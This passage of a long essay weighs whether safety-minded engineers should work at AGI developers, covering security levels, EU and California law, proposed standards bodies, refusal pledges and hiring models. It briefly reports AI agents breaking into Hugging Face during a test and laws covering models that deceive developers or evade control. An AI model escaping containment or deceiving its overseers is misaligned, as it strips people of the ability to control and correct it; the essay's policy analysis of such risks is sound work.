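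METR's sample safety framework calls for security of at least level 3. A company that met only this minimum could still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service, so it would fail Yudkowsky's criterion. GovAI's respondents gave a mean score of 1.4 to the statement that a lab's security should eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies. They may have found this easier to accept because it let security grow in proportion to a model's capabilities, whereas Yudkowsky wanted government-proof security by the time a project had an AGI.

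Ruth can't determine a company's security level by visiting its office, but the company could hire specialists to try to break in and publish what happened. This would test claims to levels 1 to 3 reasonably well. A claim to level 5 is much harder to test, because a hired team doesn't have a major government's money, spies or patience.

### Criteria from someone who left OpenAI

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI after three years on teams preparing for AI systems smarter than most people. His *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) sets out eight principles that draw on the history of the Manhattan Project. He assumed that the people making dangerous decisions might be biased, misinformed or deliberately manipulated, and he wanted rules that would limit the harm if those people were wrong.

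Two of the principles concern high-risk decisions. A developer should seek the broadest legitimate authority it can get for such a decision, and should at least involve people with no conflict of interest. It shouldn't impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit.

Four more principles apply to a developer that justifies its actions by the need to beat a rival. It should write down the conditions under which it would stop racing, and plan how to stop. It should keep checking how close its rivals really are, weigh the harm of their winning against the risks of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. Saunders also warned against giving power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable. His last principle is to notice when you can no longer uphold the others, and he thought the safest default then was to leave.

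Saunders ranked the evidence that a developer might give for a system's safety. He put mathematical proof and precise theory first, though he didn't expect either to be possible for AI. A safety case, which argues that dangerous behaviour can't happen, comes next if the scientific community broadly accepts it and experiments support it. Extensive tests that try and fail to bring out dangerous capabilities are weaker evidence. Patching dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause ranks much lower, since the developer can't know how many similar problems remain. An argument that no independent person has examined ranks lower still, and "vibes" rank last.

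This ranking is probably the most useful part for an outsider. Ruth could read what a company has published about its latest model and see roughly where it falls, though she might need help to judge whether a safety case has flaws.

His standard for net benefit is harder to apply. He first suggested that the benefits might have to be ten times the harms. After readers objected that this would cripple honest developers, he moved towards something like a 95 per cent chance of doing more good than harm, allowing for bias. A company could reach either figure by choosing convenient assumptions, so he has good reason to demand that independent people also review the calculation.

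### What the law required by late 2026

Schuett and colleagues described one way practices become law. Companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators then make the standards binding. By December 2026, several of the practices in their survey had become legal duties in Europe and California.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to notify the European Commission about them and to assess and reduce the models' systemic risks. The Commission says most relevant providers have signed a code of practice that explains how to do this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance with the Act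 in other ways.

Signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) promise to write and follow a safety and security framework and to keep systemic risks at an acceptable level. Their security measures must protect against insiders as well as outside thieves, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The code also recognises that signatories will often have to match at least the state of the art, so a measure may be good enough one year but not the next.

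The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these providers since 2 August 2026. According to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can now demand documents, obtain access to models and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

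California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It puts the heaviest duties on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers causes such as help with making weapons and a model evading its developer's control.

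The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors, governs itself and handles risks from its internal use of a model. The company must also send the state summaries of any assessments of these internal risks, normally every three months. In 2023, GovAI's respondents gave only moderate support, a mean of 1.0, to treating internal use of a model like an outside release.

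Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident in itself only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, apparently without injuring anyone. Developers would have to report an escape of that kind only if it met another part of the definition, such as the model deceiving the developer to get around its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

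California law now makes companies disclose their risk assessments and safety measures, and protects employees who raise concerns. Saunders had considered these the two most important parts of an earlier California bill, SB 1047.

Other states have followed California's model. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the accounting firm KPMG. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that WSGR Data Advisor describes as the first state law to require independent audits. Large developers must commission one every year from 2028. The auditor will see unredacted documents, and the public will get a summary and a redacted report. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which a large developer could easily afford. Connecticut has barred retaliation against AI whistleblowers since 1 October 2026. At the federal level, President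 Trump's executive order of June 2026 favoured voluntary cooperation.

### The proposed standards bodies

By autumn 2026, a US standards body for frontier AI was still only a plan. Hassabis had proposed one in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would resemble FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under federal supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would encourage developers to vet key staff, maintain strong cybersecurity and give safety research enough resources. If necessary, it could coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis hoped to have it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global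 AI watchdog* (2026).

Nate Soares of MIRI was disappointed that the proposal had no plan for handling models that evaluators found dangerous. Hassabis had a partial answer, since a model that failed could eventually be kept off the American market. But his reviews take place before release, and a company might use a model internally for months without planning to release it. SB 53 already goes further on internal use.

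The plan changed in September. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that the three companies intended to set up the body without government oversight, after a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which first reported the news, said they hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers were undecided.

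李's Chinese-language article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* adds that the working group wanted to specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary safety commitments. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face the first round of assessments. The possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, one of the few people Yudkowsky had been unwilling to rule out as a technical leader, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. If the body launches, Ruth could use its criteria, but the companies she wants to judge would largely have written them.

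### Matching the practices to the six criteria

The practices cover some of Yudkowsky's criteria much better than others. The table lists the closest practice for each criterion and notes where no practice tests what he cared about.

| Yudkowsky's criterion | Closest checkable practice | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | A published account of who can approve or block a release | California requires a description of internal governance, but no particular structure |
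| Closure | Review of research for possible harms before publication | Voluntary |
| Opsec | A stated RAND level, tested by outside specialists | Europe and California require security measures, but not a RAND level |
| Common good commitment | **None.** A written plan for using AGI would show only what the company promises | Voluntary |
| Alignment mindset | **None.** A published alignment strategy and the share of staff working on safety show effort | California requires a risk framework, which doesn't test understanding |
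| Resources | Comparison of released models on public benchmarks | No law requires a lead |

The two criteria with no corresponding practice depend most on what people think and want. The checkable list therefore omits what matters most to someone who believes, as Yudkowsky does, that success depends on alignment mindset. It may still cover most of what a person more worried about theft or reckless releases needs.

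Yudkowsky counted large resources in a project's favour, whereas California treats them as a sign that a developer is dangerous enough to need rules. Public benchmarks can show which company has released the best model, but they don't cover anything a rival hasn't released.

### Passing every check and still being dangerous

A company can satisfy many of these rules by setting itself an easy test. SB 53 lets each developer define the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Suppose one company sets its threshold at a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and another sets it at a model that can help a trained biologist make one. The second company is more cautious, so it will cross its threshold first and have to report more alarming results. A reader comparing the two reports might conclude that the second company was more dangerous.

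Hidden arrangements can also cancel out a good policy. Saunders recalls that an early draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, didn't say whether the company would release a system it had rated a "Critical" danger. He and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release systems in its two highest risk categories unless it could reduce the danger. An outsider with a checklist would have given the company credit for that commitment.

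But the chief executive could overrule the safety advisers. Saunders also learned on leaving that OpenAI was threatening to take away departing employees' vested equity, which could be worth millions, if they criticised the company. It had kept this secret from current staff. He pointed out that OpenAI could have fired a safety adviser who disagreed with a decision and then pressured them into silence. Nobody reading the framework could have known how little protection the advisers had until the arrangement became public, after which the company took steps to undo it.

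Supporters of checkable criteria can reply that Ruth learns more when a company fails a check than when it passes one. If a company won't let outsiders test its models or won't say who can stop a release, she has a good reason to turn it down, whatever its leaders believe. She can use the list to rule companies out and then look harder at the rest.

Better wording would also close some loopholes. A company can easily satisfy a criterion that it have a safety committee, but would find it harder to satisfy one that also requires the committee to have the power to block a release and its members to be free to speak publicly if someone overrules them.

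Publishing frameworks also helps, even when companies choose their own thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the European code, so readers can see whose promises are weaker. California law also prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Neither measure would catch a company that honestly follows a bad framework.

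### Whether a company can actually stop

Many safety plans depend on a developer stopping when its tests find something dangerous. In *Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment is organizationally hard*, Raemon argues that this takes a particular kind of organisation, because the company might have to hold back for a long time while rivals advance, staff get bored and managers find reasons to play down the latest result. A written policy to stop doesn't show that a company could do this.

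GovAI's survey hints at the difficulty. Respondents broadly agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Those at AGI labs, who would have to do the pausing, agreed less strongly than everyone else (a mean of 1.4 against 1.9), though the difference wasn't statistically significant in so small a sample.

Outsiders can see some of a company's preparation. METR's sample framework compares each measured risk with tiers fixed in advance, adds a margin for uncertainty and requires independent verification for the most serious decisions. Ruth could ask whether a company has such a procedure and when it last used it. GovAI's list included practising an emergency plan, which might involve switching a system off, so she could also ask for the date of the latest drill. Even if an afternoon's drill showed that engineers knew how to switch a system off,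 she still wouldn't know whether the board would accept a year without a new model.

Saunders suggested that during a long stop, a developer could work on products and reliability instead of making its models more capable, because he thought sending everyone home was unrealistic. Continuing this work would keep revenue coming in and give engineers something to do, which would address two of the pressures that make stopping hard. A company could publish such a plan and test it by moving one research team to this work for several months.

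The best evidence would be a decision to delay a valuable model, with enough detail for outsiders to confirm that the company gave something up. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI would slow down. To count that in OpenAI's favour, Ruth would need to know which work it had postponed and for how long, but a company has commercial reasons to keep those details private.

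### Detailed rules for a technology nobody understands yet

Some alignment researchers think it's too early to write detailed specifications for AGI. In high-reliability engineering, engineers know exactly what a system should do in every situation that matters. A bridge, for example, has to stand and sway no more than a certain amount under a given load and wind, and engineers can calculate and test whether it meets that requirement. Nobody could write an equivalent specification for an AGI that founds and runs a company for years, because much of its value would come from doing things its owners hadn't thought of. Similarly, nobody in 1994 could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud-computing business.

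One answer is to specify only what the system must never do, such as break the law, but the sceptics reply that developers don't know how to guarantee that either. Another is to make small parts of a system extremely reliable, such as by ensuring that a model resists a certain kind of attack 99.99 per cent of the time. But a car that almost never fails on a warm, dry indoor track may fail at once on a cold, wet road. An AGI working on its own would face situations that its developers could not safely reproduce in a test, so good test results would be little evidence of how it would behave in them unless the developers also understood why it behaved as it did.

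People who work on current models have some reason to be less pessimistic. Part of their safety work is writing long descriptions of how a model should respond to medical questions, requests for weapons and many other situations. These descriptions grow as the models improve, and the people who write them may expect the same method to keep working. The sceptics think AGI will need more engineering discipline than developers can yet supply, and that a long specification could make a company look ready when it isn't.

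This dispute affects some criteria more than others. A company can protect its weights, report accidents and let an independent group block a release without knowing how AGI will work. Rules about how an AGI should behave, or which test results would prove it safe, depend much more on knowledge that nobody has. A pledge could therefore set strict requirements for a company's conduct without treating any particular test as proof of alignment.

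Even rules about conduct can go out of date. SB 53 defines the models it covers by the computing power used to train them, but a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model with less. The law therefore requires an annual review of its definitions, and Hassabis wanted his standards body to revise its tests perhaps every quarter. A pledge that Ruth signed in 2026 would need similar revision. She would have to trust whoever chose the new criteria, or keep the right to withdraw when the criteria changed.

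## The case for working only for organisations that meet the criteria

The commenter who suggested the adequacy pledge in 2022 argued that if everyone with a good way of making decisions declined to cooperate with bad organisations, those organisations would be at a disadvantage. A company that conscientious engineers avoid has to hire from the people who are left, or change enough that the others would work there. If the engineers pledge publicly, its managers can see whom they are losing.

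### Refusal as a policy

A large company will barely notice if Ruth, an engineer worried about AGI, turns down its job offer. If she considers only the effects of her own refusal, she will probably conclude that it makes no difference and take the job. Other worried engineers can reason the same way, and the company ends up hiring all of them.

The commenter was drawing on functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to the standard theories of rational choice. One of these is causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes. The paper illustrates the difference with a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think exactly alike. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A causal decision theorist reasons that her choice can't affect her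 twin's, so she defects, and so does her twin. A functional decision theorist realises that her twin will reach whatever conclusion she reaches, so she cooperates.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sums up the rule as choosing how you would like every instance of your decision procedure to behave. Ruth would therefore compare a world where everyone who reasons as she does takes the job with one where they all decline it.

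Voting raises the same problem on a larger scale. Under causal decision theory, almost every vote is pointless, because one ballot hardly ever decides an election. People often answer that if everyone thought like that, nobody would vote. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) defends this answer on the grounds that a voter who stays at home should expect the people most like her to stay at home too. Engineers' decisions aren't perfectly correlated, but the paper argues that functional decision theory becomes relevant even if people's decisions are only modestly correlated and modestly transparent to others. A public pledge makes them more transparent, because an employer can read in advance what its signers will do.

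Ruth doesn't know whose decisions are correlated with hers. *Characterising Decision Theories* points out that nobody can yet say how a follower of the theory would find this out, even in principle. She might know 500 engineers who fear AGI as much as she does, but if half of them see that fear as a reason to join a company's safety team, that half aren't making the same decision as her. Thinking in policies also multiplies the downsides of refusing. If everyone like Ruth declines, the company loses all its most worried candidates at once, and people who favour working inside expect this to make the company less careful.

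Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, reaches a similar rule in *What just happened?* (2026), mostly for more ordinary reasons. He advises people to assume that they are choosing for many others besides themselves. Some of those others will copy Ruth because they trust her, or because her refusal makes their own less awkward. He also thinks underestimating your influence is worse than overestimating it, because your actions matter more in the cases where you have underestimated it. He would rather people applied the rule too widely than too narrowly, and expects this would make them much less likely to join an unethical organisation to limit its harm.

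*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 reply to Ngo, objects that people must first check how many others share their values. If safety-minded staff need the support of half the company to win a dispute but have only 5 per cent, they should concentrate on persuading new recruits. The percentages are illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to refusing to work for an organisation, because if only ten people share that policy, only ten people will refuse.

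### How many refusals would change a company's mind

A simple model can show how many people might be enough. All its figures are invented. Let N be the number of pledgers a company would otherwise have employed, v the value of each one above their replacement, and C the cost of meeting the criteria. A company that cares only about money will comply if

N × v > C.

Suppose that complying with the criteria would delay a model, at a cost of $1 billion, and that each pledger is worth $5 million more to the company than the person it would hire instead. Doing without forty pledgers would cost the company $200 million, which is less than the delay, so it would not comply. The two costs are equal at 200 pledgers, and with any more than that, complying would be less expensive.

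The $5 million loss depends on how replaceable the engineer is. If an engineer produces $20 million of value and a replacement would produce 75 per cent of that, the company loses the remaining $5 million. The next table keeps the $20 million and the $1 billion delay fixed.

| Share of the work a replacement can do | Value of each pledger above replacement | Loss from 40 pledgers | Loss from 200 pledgers | Pledgers needed to match the delay |
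|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 million | $400 million | $2 billion | 100 |
| 75% | $5 million | $200 million | $1 billion | 200 |
| 90% | $2 million | $80 million | $400 million | 500 |
| 95% | $1 million | $40 million | $200 million | 1,000 |

If 3,000 people in the world can do this work, an organised campaign might recruit 200 of them, which is less than 7 per cent. A thousand would be a third. Organisers who can't recruit that many would do better to look for people with rare skills. Losing several such people may even hurt a company more than the sum of the individual losses. If only eight of its engineers can rescue a failing training run, losing all eight does more than eight times the damage of losing the first.

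Signatories whom the company wouldn't have hired don't reduce its workforce. If 1,000 people sign and only 40 of them could have got a job there, the company loses 40 workers. Managers know this, so they will discount a long list of students and sympathisers. The public tallies proposed in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* would be harder to dismiss because they would count only people already working at a frontier developer.

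With several companies, the adequacy pledge works like a prize for the first to comply. Suppose meeting the criteria would cost each of four companies $1 billion, and 240 pledgers, worth $5 million each to an employer, refuse to work for any that hasn't met them. The first company to comply can recruit all 240, gaining $1.2 billion. A second would have to share them and, with 120 each, would gain only $600 million for its $1 billion, so it would not comply. The pledge has then produced one adequate project, which is what Yudkowsky hoped for, but that project has accepted a delay while its three rivals have not. Its new recruits would have to be good enough to make up the lost time.

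The pledge is also all or nothing. Suppose $150 million of the $1 billion would pay for better security. The original 40 pledgers, worth $200 million, could win that improvement if they had promised to work for any company with good security. Under the adequacy pledge they stay away until the company meets all six criteria, so it gains nothing by improving security alone. People who agree with Yudkowsky that a partly reformed project is still almost certain to fail will accept this loss, but those who think better security is valuable by itself should prefer a narrower pledge.

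### Joining the best company available

The commenter's fallback clause would let signers join the top organisation while none is adequate. Anyone signing in 2026 would probably need that clause immediately. In July, the Future of Life Institute graded nine AI companies on safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that existential safety was the weakest category across the industry. The institute credited companies for their research and monitoring, but judged that these would not stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control.

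The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and its graders included several prominent people who share that concern. Four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey, and the institute relied largely on public information. A different panel might have graded more generously. But anyone willing to sign an adequacy pledge probably has standards close to this panel's.

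The fallback lets signers keep earning a living in their field and stay skilled enough to be useful if an adequate project appears. It also gives companies a reason to improve before they can meet the full standard. Suppose 80 points on a scale is adequate, company A has 45 and company B has 43. Neither can hire a signer under the strict pledge, but A can hire all of them under the fallback, so B might spend heavily to overtake it. If the two keep overtaking each other, both could move a long way towards 80.

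They might also stop at 46. If B decides it can't catch up, A can keep the signers without improving further, and can even get a little worse. The clause removes the fixed bar that let signers bargain by refusing to join, because the best company knows they will come anyway. It also concentrates talent in one place, which would be excellent if the project there were adequate, but would just help an inadequate project reach AGI sooner.

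Anthropic shows that the best available company can seem far from adequate to its own staff. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, notes that it has presented itself as the more responsible developer since its founders left OpenAI in 2021, so many signers would probably choose it under the fallback. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of racing to build superintelligence. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners.

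Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Yudkowsky wanted all staff to expect alignment to be extremely hard, and Hubinger's candour is some evidence of that attitude, but it doesn't substitute for a plan.

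As a compromise, the fallback could let signers join the best company only if it also met a few urgent requirements, such as security against criminal gangs and an independent group with the power to stop a release. The leading company would then have to do more than stay ahead of its rivals.

### Respectable staff and the race

Another argument for refusing is that safety researchers help an inadequate company simply by being there. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt argues that a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. Remmelt calls this safety-washing. On this view, Ruth's good reputation is part of the reason the company would hire her.

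A commenter replied that if Ruth stays away, somebody else will take the job and the safety-washing will continue "just marginally less effectively". Remmelt had already accepted part of this, writing "I'd rather see less talented sketchy-looking people join the AGI labs", because the public would then find it easier to see what the companies were doing. How much a refusal matters must depend on who is refusing. A famous professor who joins a safety team can reassure a senator, but Ruth is one of hundreds of engineers the senator has never heard of, so she lends the company very little legitimacy by herself.

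Remmelt therefore directed much of the criticism at people who advise others. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that aims to help people do good, listed jobs at Anthropic and other AGI companies on its job board as "handpicked". Remmelt complained that some had little to do with safety, and that readers could click through to an application without seeing 80,000 Hours' own warnings. 80,000 Hours removed one listing, for a software engineer, that on a second look seemed more focused on capabilities. It kept most of the others, arguing that even a non-safety role at a lab could be the best career step for some readers.

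Remmelt wanted 80,000 Hours and similar groups to jointly stop recommending these jobs and to explain publicly that the companies had not kept their side of the bargain. Such an announcement could reach thousands of candidates, so the argument from legitimacy is much stronger for these groups than for a single engineer.

Safety staff may also speed up the race through the work itself. Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic developed the method, partly as a step towards supervising more capable systems. It also made chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT pleasant to use, and Ngo considers ChatGPT's launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI.

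Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo answers with an OpenAI result in which people preferred the output of a model trained with RLHF to that of a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. Another researcher pointed out that the smaller model may have looked better than it was because OpenAI had trained it to please the raters. But pleasing people was a large part of what a popular chatbot needed to do, so the result still counts against Christiano's argument.

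It is harder to show that the race would have been slower if the researchers had refused. A commenter on an earlier post in Ngo's *What just happened?* series suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. If so, another team might soon have built something like ChatGPT. Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he is confident that people who set out to advance alignment ahead of capabilities mostly did the opposite. He thinks others should be slow to trust them with power.

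This history gives Ruth a reason to be suspicious of safety jobs as well as capabilities jobs, though it doesn't show that every safety job is harmful. An OpenAI researcher who drafted a project-level pledge said the pledge would have ruled out making RLHF work better but allowed research on how RLHF goes wrong.

### How a job affects judgement

Someone who takes a job intending to leave if the company behaves badly will have to decide, as an employee, whether it has. Ngo thinks many of his colleagues went wrong in making this judgment. Arguments about marginal impact compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. An employee can nearly always imagine that things would have been worse if he had turned down the job and someone more reckless had taken it.

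Ngo gives the example of "overhangs". If chips are plentiful and algorithms are poor, one good idea could cause a sudden jump in capability, so some researchers argued that steady progress now would be safer than a leap later. Others applied the same reasoning to investment or public understanding. Ngo objects that when people concerned with safety have found reasons to speed up every input to AI, nothing is left to slow it down. He recalls Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a possible surplus of computing power. Ngo did not seriously doubt him until he heard that Altman also planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to that surplus.

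Ngo compares such arguments to an investor's plan to ride a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts. The plan might work, but the investor must predict what everyone else will do while they are trying to predict him, and his own buying makes the bubble bigger.

Another critic of OpenAI described a friend who had thought hard about the ethics of working there and decided that it was good alignment work. A few months after quitting, the friend was aghast at concerns they had earlier dismissed. The critic also thought that employers could change the question researchers ask. A researcher under pressure begins to ask whether a project could ever be useful to safety, rather than how much it would help, and the answer is usually yes.

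These accounts come from people who left the companies or distrust them. Employees who stayed and judged well have less reason to write such an account, and former employees make new friends whose approval can also affect what they believe. Still, Ngo was describing his own mistakes as well as other people's, and he says that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

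Supporters of non-employment pledges conclude that it's better to avoid this pressure. One advocate argued that researchers face particularly bad incentives at a company that puts capabilities ahead of safety and whose statements about safety aren't credible. A researcher who has promised not to work there doesn't have to resist those incentives every day. If many people promise publicly, each of them also learns that others are worried enough to change their careers. The advocate wanted both these pledges and promises by employees.

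A non-employment pledge is also easy to check. Anyone can find out whether a researcher has joined a frontier developer. It is much harder to learn whether she is arguing for caution there or refusing the right projects.

A permanent non-employment pledge gives up the bargaining power in the hiring model, though. An adequacy pledge gives a company a financial reason to reform, because it can win back $1 billion worth of engineers by doing so. If those engineers have pledged never to work there, their absence gives it no such reason. A permanent pledge can still slow the company down or damage its reputation. Signers who also want to reward improvement could promise to stay away for, say, three years and then reconsider.

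People who refuse from the start also get little credit for it. A member of the alignment research group ACS said that in early 2023 its researchers discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to work through a problem before answering, but chose not to publish them. The group later struggled to keep staff and raise money, and the member thought it might have grown and become famous if it had pursued the ideas. The member added that people admire Daniel Kokotajlo for the way he left OpenAI, but that someone with even better foresight would never have joined, so nobody would have heard of them.

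This objection is a good reason to make the pledge public. If Ruth signed before she had any offers and later turned one down, she would have a record that funders and colleagues could recognise. It would probably bring her less attention than resigning from a famous company.

### Is it just moral purity?

Critics sometimes say that people who refuse these jobs care more about their own innocence than about what happens to the world. Defenders can reply with the policy argument, which justifies refusal by the effect of many people refusing. They can also reply, without requiring Ruth to predict those effects herself, that a simple rule protects her from the kind of reasoning Ngo describes.

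One commenter on the earlier post in the *What just happened?* series explained that once a community settles on a set of rules, changing them is difficult and conspicuous. Someone who judges each case by its consequences can decide that joining an AGI company has become a good idea and tell others, and even herself, that she is responding to new evidence. The situation changes constantly, so there is always some new evidence to cite. If she has publicly promised not to take such a job, she has to admit that she is breaking or revising her promise, and her friends can ask why.

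Another commenter thought people should follow ethics a five-year-old could understand, such as telling the truth and not speeding up a dangerous technology. This commenter saw no sign that people who had tried cleverer strategies had done better.

A critic in the same discussion replied that people can rationalise their choice of rules too. People who all value integrity may disagree about whether it requires volunteering every important fact or only never lying, and about whether any moral rule forbids advancing AI capabilities. Someone who wants a job at OpenAI can choose the principle that allows it. Another participant asked where refusal should stop, and whether it meant giving up ChatGPT.

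The written adequacy pledge partly addresses this criticism. It covers only employment, so Ruth can still use a chatbot, and the criteria exist before she has an offer to justify. But someone still has to decide whether a company has met them. If Ruth decides this herself when she has a tempting offer, she has as much room to rationalise as the people she criticises, and more than she would have under a non-employment pledge.

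If careful people inside companies that fail the criteria do prevent accidents, a community that reliably keeps its pledge to stay out will do harm. Defenders therefore need some confidence that refusing to work there is generally right before they can value a rule that makes people stick to it.

### Paying for the harm instead

Some people hope to avoid the choice by taking the job and donating part of their pay. One participant in a discussion of employee pledges suggested that workers at AI companies donate to safety causes to offset the harm from their capabilities work, much as people buy carbon offsets. The participant wasn't sure whether the right amount was 1 per cent of salary or 200 per cent, and wanted someone to work it out.

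One reply guessed that it was around 100 per cent on average, with wide variation. The respondent thought that a unit of safety did perhaps 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities did harm, but that safety was very hard to buy. At that rate, Ruth would work for nothing and leave the world no better off than if she had refused.

The proposer was more hopeful about everyone giving a little. They guessed that the world spent 1,000 times as much on AI capabilities as on safety, and thought that the ratio could fall to 10 to 1 if everyone working on capabilities pledged 10 per cent of their pay to safety. That would require companies to spend nearly all their money on staff. If pay were, say, a fifth of capabilities spending, the pledge would bring the ratio to about 48 to 1. Safety would still get about 21 times as much money as before, if useful projects could absorb it.

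Many participants still disliked the idea of offsetting this work with donations. Some thought that no donation could make up for helping to build something that might kill everyone, and one asked what would happen if the law let people offset a murder. A more practical objection was that a donation may not hedge against the donor being wrong. If Ruth works on safety at an AI company and donates to people who share her theory of how to make AI safe, both her work and her donations will have done harm if the theory turns out to be harmful. A better offset would pay for something that helps if she is mistaken, such as a group campaigning to restrain her employer.

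Offsets also fail to do most of what a pledge is for. The company gets the full benefit of Ruth's work, so in the hiring model she doesn't count towards N. She also still has a reason to please her managers, because a bigger salary lets her do more good. One critic said that to resist that pressure she would have to "burn" nearly everything she earned above about $100,000 by giving it to a random ineffective charity. If she couldn't use the extra money even to do good, she would find it easier to refuse a bad project. But she would still want interesting work and her colleagues' respect, and the company would still have her labour.

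Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. Leaving without the equity made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing for the company's shares, although he still owned equity in OpenAI.

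## The case for working inside organisations that fall short

Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon called on other employees at AI companies to follow his lead. The people most likely to listen are those who already worry about AI. If they all left, the companies would carry on with the staff who don't worry, and some people who share Coxon's fears think that would be worse.

A participant in a 2026 discussion of employee pledges argued that whoever replaces a worried researcher will on average be slightly less able and much less aware of the risks, so the company will work almost as fast but with less care. In the participant's view, if large numbers of worried people had quit years ago, AI agents would still have started to misbehave, perhaps a year later than they did, but at companies that disclosed less and hid the problem instead of fixing it. Those companies also wouldn't be asking for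 regulation, so a pause would be less likely.

### If half the worried staff leave

Suppose an AI company employs 1,000 people, of whom 200 are seriously concerned about AGI. Half of the 200 resign, and the company replaces them with 100 people who each do 95 per cent as much work. The table compares two cases. In the first, only 5 per cent of the recruits are concerned, because other worried people refuse to apply; in the second, 20 per cent are. The last row assumes that the company divides its staff at random into 100 teams of ten.

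| | Before | After, 5% of recruits concerned | After, 20% of recruits concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned staff | 200 | 105 | 120 |
| Output | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Teams with no concerned member | 11 | 33 | 28 |

The company loses 0.5 per cent of its output and nearly half of its concerned staff. Even if the recruits did only 75 per cent as much work as the people they replaced, it would lose only 2.5 per cent of its output. Because everyone who left was concerned, the share of concerned staff falls steeply even if the recruits are as likely to be concerned as the original staff were.

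The number of teams matters because it may take only one person to ask why everybody is ignoring an odd test result. After the resignations, about three times as many teams have nobody likely to ask. But real companies don't assign people at random. They probably put many worried employees in safety teams, so the teams that train models may have had few to begin with.

An open letter from July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", gives a rough idea of how many employees are concerned. Its signatories asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI development. On the day it was published, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's and DeepMind's, according to a count based on LinkedIn headcounts and quoted by thezvi (2026) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Some worried people surely didn't sign, and some signatories may be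 only mildly worried. But if only 33 of the 1,000 employees were concerned, the company would have less caution to lose, because 71 of the 100 teams would already have no concerned member. Losing half of the 33 would raise that to 84.

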